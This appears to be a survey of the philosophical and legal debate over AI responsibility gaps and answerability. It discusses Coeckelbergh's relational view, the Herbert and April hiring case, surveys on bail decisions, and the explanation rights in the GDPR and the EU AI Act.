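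Baum and colleagues therefore insist on records that the professor can compare with her instructions. Justifications that no human can read would not be enough, however many there were. They think people should put off using high-risk agents that can't meet such requirements. So the student is still owed an answer when there is no explanation, but the professor may lose her permission to use the agent. This supports Coeckelbergh's conclusion more than it threatens it, although it calls for transparency about a pattern of actions over weeks, not about the inside of a neural network.

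Baum and colleagues worry less than Kiener did in 2024 about having too many answerable people. They call the order in which people should answer a tractable governance problem but don't propose an order. A relational view suggests starting with whoever dealt with the patient. A loan applicant would go to the bank, and the bank would have to get what it needs from its supplier. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person supervising AI agents, so it would need more work to cover a bank.

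### Explainability and responsibility gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio, another philosopher of technology, doubts that explainability should be so central. In a 2024 book, he calls it one interesting element of a strategy against responsibility gaps, but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing them. Kozlovski (2025) quotes this passage in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* and reads it as a warning against expecting technology to solve the whole problem.

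Santoni de Sio helped develop the theory of meaningful human control. One of its requirements is that at least one person understands what a system can do and appreciates her own responsibility for it. The theory counts people, rules and institutions as parts of the system, so better training or a better way to contest decisions can help meet this requirement. In the Uber crash, the safety driver needed suitable training and a realistic chance to act, not just to be named as the responsible person.

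Coeckelbergh already agrees that explainability isn't sufficient, but his demand for transparent enough systems makes it harder for him to agree that it isn't necessary. He can still reply that Santoni de Sio is asking a different question, since finding a responsible person may not require explainability even if giving the answers that person owes does. For example, a hospital might close a responsibility gap by putting one senior doctor in charge of everything an opaque system recommends. Patients would then know whom to ask, but the doctor couldn't tell them why the system had recommended surgery.

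Kozlovski agrees that explainability isn't all that matters, but argues that avoiding a responsibility gap often depends on access to the system's reasons. In an example he takes from the 2022 paper by Baum, Mantel and colleagues, an HR executive named Herbert follows an accredited hiring system's recommendation to reject a candidate named April. Herbert is justified in believing that the system is fair, but it is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it rejected April. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is a mere messenger, and that it is hard to hold him directly responsible in any sense, including answerability.

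Kiener's account implies the opposite. Herbert contributed to a type of harm that he had a duty to guard against, so April can demand an answer from him. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Kozlovski counts people as answerable if they are in a position to explain, while Kiener counts them as answerable if others may demand an answer. But Kozlovski's usage has the awkward consequence that a company could make its managers less answerable by buying a system that none of them understands. Coeckelbergh's paper avoids this by holding that someone who can't explain her decision "fails to act responsibly" towards those affected, so she still has a duty, which she fails to meet.

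But Kozlovski is right that Herbert's duty is of limited use to April if he knows nothing about her case. An audit of many applications could reveal the bias without examining how the system works internally. To learn whether the bias is why she didn't get the job, April needs to know what would have happened if someone else had submitted the same application.

Kozlovski worries mainly about cases in which even full access to the reasons wouldn't settle the matter. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. The same could be true of two job candidates with very different strengths. If one of them asks why the other got the job, the honest answer may be that either choice was reasonable and somebody had to make it. An explanation that gave a decisive reason would then be misleading, however transparent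 the system was.

### Unequal vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this debate pays too much attention to knowledge and control. They call the two conditions "a red herring" for identifying what is distinctive about AI, because humans often fail to meet them too. Psychologists have found that unnoticed cues, hunger and tiredness can influence people's choices, and that people often invent reasons for their actions without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable some of these findings are. Still, people hold one another responsible without having perfect self-knowledge.

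Vallor and Vierkant treat responsibility as a skill that takes practice and that other people's reactions help to maintain. When someone you have hurt is angry with you, you may feel ashamed and take more care next time. This works only if you are vulnerable to the other person's reaction. Software isn't vulnerable in this way, and the people behind it are often too far away or too numerous for the reaction to reach any of them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

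They illustrate it with a misdiagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one version, a doctor makes the mistake and can't say why, even in hindsight. She is still clearly the person who must answer, and the patient's pain may make her more careful. In another version, the patient gets the diagnosis from an automated system, and a medical professional who never meets patients checks samples of its results. It is unclear whether the patient should turn to this professional, a data scientist or someone else on the team. In a third version, a doctor invented and built the system and is its only user. She understands its mistake no better than anyone else, but she is obviously answerable.

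The inventor's case strongly suggests that the automated version is missing a person in the right relationship to the patient, rather than an explanation. Vallor and Vierkant draw on Coeckelbergh for this point and endorse his call to make the humans behind AI more answerable, adding that it matters which human answers. For a related reason, Tigard's proposal seems incomplete to them, because it treats the exchange mainly as a transfer of information and leaves out the moral emotions.

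Their other main example is an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years ago she could have called the operations department and argued for him. Now an automated system rebooks him, and she can only read the result off a screen. She is vulnerable to his anger, but she did not cause his problem and cannot solve it. Making her vulnerable without giving her power does not improve responsibility in this case, and it is unfair to her.

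Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss this problem, but he could accept most of the diagnosis and still defend explainability. Remorse may improve a doctor's judgement even if she never finds out what went wrong, but it can't improve a neural network in the same way. To protect her next patient, the inventor has to find the fault, get someone else to find it, or stop using the system. So the forward-looking practice that Vallor and Vierkant recommend gives people another reason to want systems they can understand.

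Coeckelbergh would also have to address who gives the explanation. A loan officer who can accurately explain a refusal but has no power to reopen the case is in much the same position as the desk agent. Vallor and Vierkant don't claim to know how to make sure the right person answers. They expect the solution to resemble whatever works for large corporations, which kept their decision-makers at a distance from the people they harmed long before AI.

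## Use in explainable-AI ethics, experiments and law

Like Vallor and Vierkant, Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, builds on Coeckelbergh's relational view, but she finds that it needs changing when the people harmed are too far away to ask for anything. The computer scientist Gabriel Lima and his co-authors cite Coeckelbergh in two papers, once for the idea of answerability and once only for a way around the responsibility gap. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions without using his argument. In 2026, T. Osman published an Arabic version of Coeckelbergh's paper in *Al-Fikr al-Islāmī al-Muʿāṣir*, a journal of contemporary Islamic thought.

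### Herbert and April

Baum and colleagues (2022) justify explainable AI from the decision-maker's perspective. They cite Coeckelbergh's book *AI Ethics* in a list of works on how AI makes it harder to tell who is to blame, but they do not cite his paper on explainability. Kozlovski borrowed their hiring case, in which Herbert rejects April on the advice of a biased system.

Baum and colleagues begin with what April would lose if nobody were to blame. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who can't justly blame anyone. But many people set up and used the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust if she can't be angry with any of them. Baum and colleagues also expect people to decide more carefully when others may blame them for the result.

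April may have no good grounds for blaming the system's developers or buyer. They may have had no way to foresee that an unusual combination of facts would produce a biased result, and they may have built or bought the fairest system available. Baum and colleagues conclude that there should often be a human in the loop who makes each decision and can take direct responsibility for it.

This person also has to meet the epistemic condition. Here they rely on the idea that someone can be responsible for an act under one description but not another. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

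An explanation could put Herbert in that position. If it showed that the system had relied directly on April's race, he would know what following its advice meant. More often the signs would be indirect, such as a heavy weight on her university, hobbies and postcode. He might then notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues admit that this works only if he already knows that such systems can discriminate.

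They add a second argument, about cases where the human and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her grades from Yale, her work abroad and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that applicants with this set of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert hadn't considered. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether he would wrong April by rejecting her or harm the company by keeping her, so either decision would be arbitrary. When the system picks the same applicants he does, he would have made the same choice without it. An opaque system is therefore either pointless or prevents the human from being responsible for the decision, which is the role the company wanted a human to fill.

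This dilemma leaves out what Herbert can learn from a recommendation without an explanation. A system that agrees with him can give him reason to be more confident, just as a doctor has good reason to be more confident in a diagnosis that a colleague reaches independently. If the system disagrees, he might reread an application he had skimmed. Baum and colleagues concede that he could sometimes rely on his own and the system's track records, but reply that it's hard to establish how often anyone has picked the best applicant. That is a good reply for hiring but a weaker one for loans, where the bank at least finds out which borrowers default.

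Baum and colleagues also think Herbert needs explanations that identify the system's reasons, including what role each fact played and how much it weighed. If the system reports only that it would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale to admit her, it might be counting the bribe as evidence about April's integrity, or just disregarding her degree because of it. Herbert could agree with one of these and not the other. They admit that a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a reason, so they suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases and reading the reasons off that. Herbert would then have to trust that the simple model resembles the real one where it matters.

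Baum and colleagues say that April "deserves an explanation". But they are mainly interested in whether she can blame Herbert, and they set answerability aside, noting only that an explanation would also let him cite his reasons. In their argument, the explanation goes to Herbert, so the company could meet that requirement with a confidential screen that no applicant sees.

April's own claim to an answer would change this. She would want to know why she didn't get the job even if Herbert and the system had both ranked her last, so her claim doesn't depend on a disagreement between them. She may also know things Herbert doesn't. If he tells her that people with her qualifications tend to leave, she can reply that her family lives nearby and she plans to stay. A pattern in other people's careers is a poor reason to turn her down when he could ask her about her plans.

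### Who should justify a bail decision

Surveys can test whether people expect such answers. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) included answerability among eight kinds of responsibility in two surveys about bail. They took the concept from the philosophers David Shoemaker and Michael Davis and credited Coeckelbergh with applying it to AI in a relational way.

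In the first survey, 203 people in the United States read about human judges who followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge. In the second, 197 people read about cases that either an AI program or a human judge had decided. Attention checks reduced the samples to 200 and 194. The cases came from records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-assessment program COMPAS had scored. Each respondent read eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, covering every combination of advice or decision (grant or deny bail) and outcome (the defendant did or didn't reoffend). They then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker on a seven-point scale. In the first survey, the statement about answerability was that the adviser "should justify their advice".

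Respondents agreed more strongly with the statement about answerability than with those about any other kind of responsibility, for both AI and humans. They expected slightly less justification from AI advisers than from human ones (about 0.17 points). There was no significant difference between AI and human decision-makers. Ratings for answerability also grouped separately from those for blame and liability, and from those for tasks and authority. This fits Duff's view that answering for something is separate from taking the blame for it.

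Lima and colleagues conclude that the public wants explainable AI, at least where the stakes are high. This result fits less easily with Coeckelbergh's view that only a human can answer for a decision, because respondents agreed that an AI program should justify its own decisions. They may have meant that the program itself owed an answer, or only that someone should be able to get reasons out of it. The statement they agreed with is compatible with both views. In the first survey, respondents didn't rate the judge who took the advice, although on Coeckelbergh's account the judge is the one who has to answer.

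The statement also left out who was owed the justification. Respondents imagined reading about the cases in their local newspaper, so the surveys measured what onlookers expect, not what defendants want to know. The samples were also younger, better educated and considerably more liberal than the US population. To follow Coeckelbergh's suggestion to ask the people affected, researchers would have to survey people who had been through a bail hearing.

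### Explanations that move the blame

A year later Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, now with Jin Keun Jeong, warned that explanations could make it harder to hold the right people responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* mentions Coeckelbergh's argument only briefly, as one of several ways to address the responsibility gap. It describes him as wanting people who build and use AI to take responsibility in advance by thinking about whom they might harm. This description is compatible with his view but leaves out the demand for reasons.

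The warning concerns explanations that a system produces after reaching a decision. People often blame someone because of the reasons she acted on, so if a system appears to give reasons, they may blame the system and forget about the company that built it. An explanation may also shift blame to the person who receives it by suggesting that she controlled the outcome. Developers could encourage either mistake on purpose.

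The loan applicant's missed credit card payment shows how the second shift might happen. An explanation that cites it may help her next time, but it also directs attention to her conduct and away from whoever let one missed payment count so heavily. Lima and his co-authors see a similar danger in US employment law, where victims of discrimination carry the burden of proof. Once rejected applicants have an explanation, a company can say they have what they need to prove their case, although they neither control nor understand the system.

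The paper supports this claim with an argument and indirect evidence, but doesn't test it experimentally. In the bail surveys, for example, people blamed AI programs about as much as humans, but the case descriptions didn't include any explanation from the program, so the surveys can't show whether an explanation would have increased the blame.

Still, the danger is plausible enough to affect how an institution should answer. Coeckelbergh's insistence on a human answerer helps with the first shift, because the applicant is dealing with someone who can't claim to be merely passing on the machine's reasons. It doesn't prevent the second, which requires the loan officer to defend the bank's rule about missed payments as well as report that the applicant broke it. Lima and his co-authors would go further by having the law settle the duties of developers and users beforehand. They prefer systems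 that people can understand from the start to opaque ones with explanations added later. They also suggest that a system might have to state, along with its explanation, that it isn't an agent.

### People too far away to ask

Svetlova is concerned with people who, unlike April and the loan applicant, don't know whom to ask. Trading programs can damage an economy even if none of them malfunctions and nobody misuses them, for example when many adopt similar strategies and sell at the same moment. A crash in New York and London might then cost a Spanish farmer his income, even though he has never bought a share.

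She takes from Coeckelbergh the problem of many things and the idea that responsibility includes answering to those affected. But she thinks a direct dialogue between the trading firms and the farmer is impossible. The firms don't know beforehand whom a crash will hurt, and afterwards it may be impossible to say which firms contributed to it. When prices in the market for US government debt briefly swung sharply in October 2014, the official investigation found no single clear cause.

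Svetlova therefore proposes an intermediary, perhaps a professional association, to stand in for people like the farmer. It would study how trading programs affect one another, consult both firms and citizens, and keep track of what nobody knows or can find out. It would also take over much of the duty to know, because a single firm can't discover what its program does to the market as a whole. This departs from Coeckelbergh more than it seems to, because he wanted explainability partly so that people would know what they are doing with their tools, and Svetlova thinks people in this field often can't know that.

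The intermediary could explain to the farmer how such crashes happen. But it made none of the trades, so it can't answer for them. Unless it can also make the firms respond, the farmer has a well-informed advocate but still no answer. A professional association in the finance industry is also an odd choice to represent people the industry has harmed.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a view very close to Coeckelbergh's without mentioning him. She holds that responsibility includes giving reasons to everyone affected by what one does, and that others may ask for those reasons on their behalf. She cites Baum and colleagues on this point, although they say much less about those affected than Coeckelbergh does. She also avoids his difficulty with nonhuman patients. She says that people can give reasons only to other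 people, so they must justify to other people how they treat the rest of nature.

Buddeberg then follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young in arguing that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, including its victims, such as the badly paid workers who label data for AI companies. Coeckelbergh would see these workers as patients to whom others must answer, while Buddeberg sees them as agents as well. She means a responsibility to help put things right, which grows with a person's power to do so, rather than the shift of blame that worried Lima and his co-authors.

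### The right to an explanation in EU law

When Coeckelbergh wrote, European law already gave people some right to information about automated decisions. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It wasn't clear how much this required until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

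A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit check by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It did so although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court ruled that she is entitled to an explanation that enables her to "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

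The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but it needn't hand over the algorithm. The Court thought a bare formula would not be intelligible enough, and that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret can't simply refuse. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that there is a procedure for examining such material in private.

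This fits Coeckelbergh's view that an explanation should serve the person affected and needn't be complete. But the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, with which the customer had no contract, and not on the phone company that turned her away. The phone company chose to rely on the score, so on Coeckelbergh's view it would be answerable too. Article 15 also concerns how a company used someone's data. It doesn't require anyone to defend the refusal as reasonable, or require a human being to give the explanation.

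The right to an explanation of the logic is also aimed at automated decisions. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the rule may well not cover the person Coeckelbergh had in mind, a loan officer who uses a score and then makes her own decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to Coeckelbergh's position. It applies to decisions an organisation bases on an AI system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The person concerned can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so April could ask Herbert's company for one.

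The article also limits who may ask for an explanation, which Coeckelbergh's "affected" doesn't. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The baker whose new competitor got a loan has no claim, because the bank's decision wasn't about him, and neither does Svetlova's farmer.

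The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the new date in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since its original date in August 2026. However, the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that it owes April nothing under Article 86 until December 2027.
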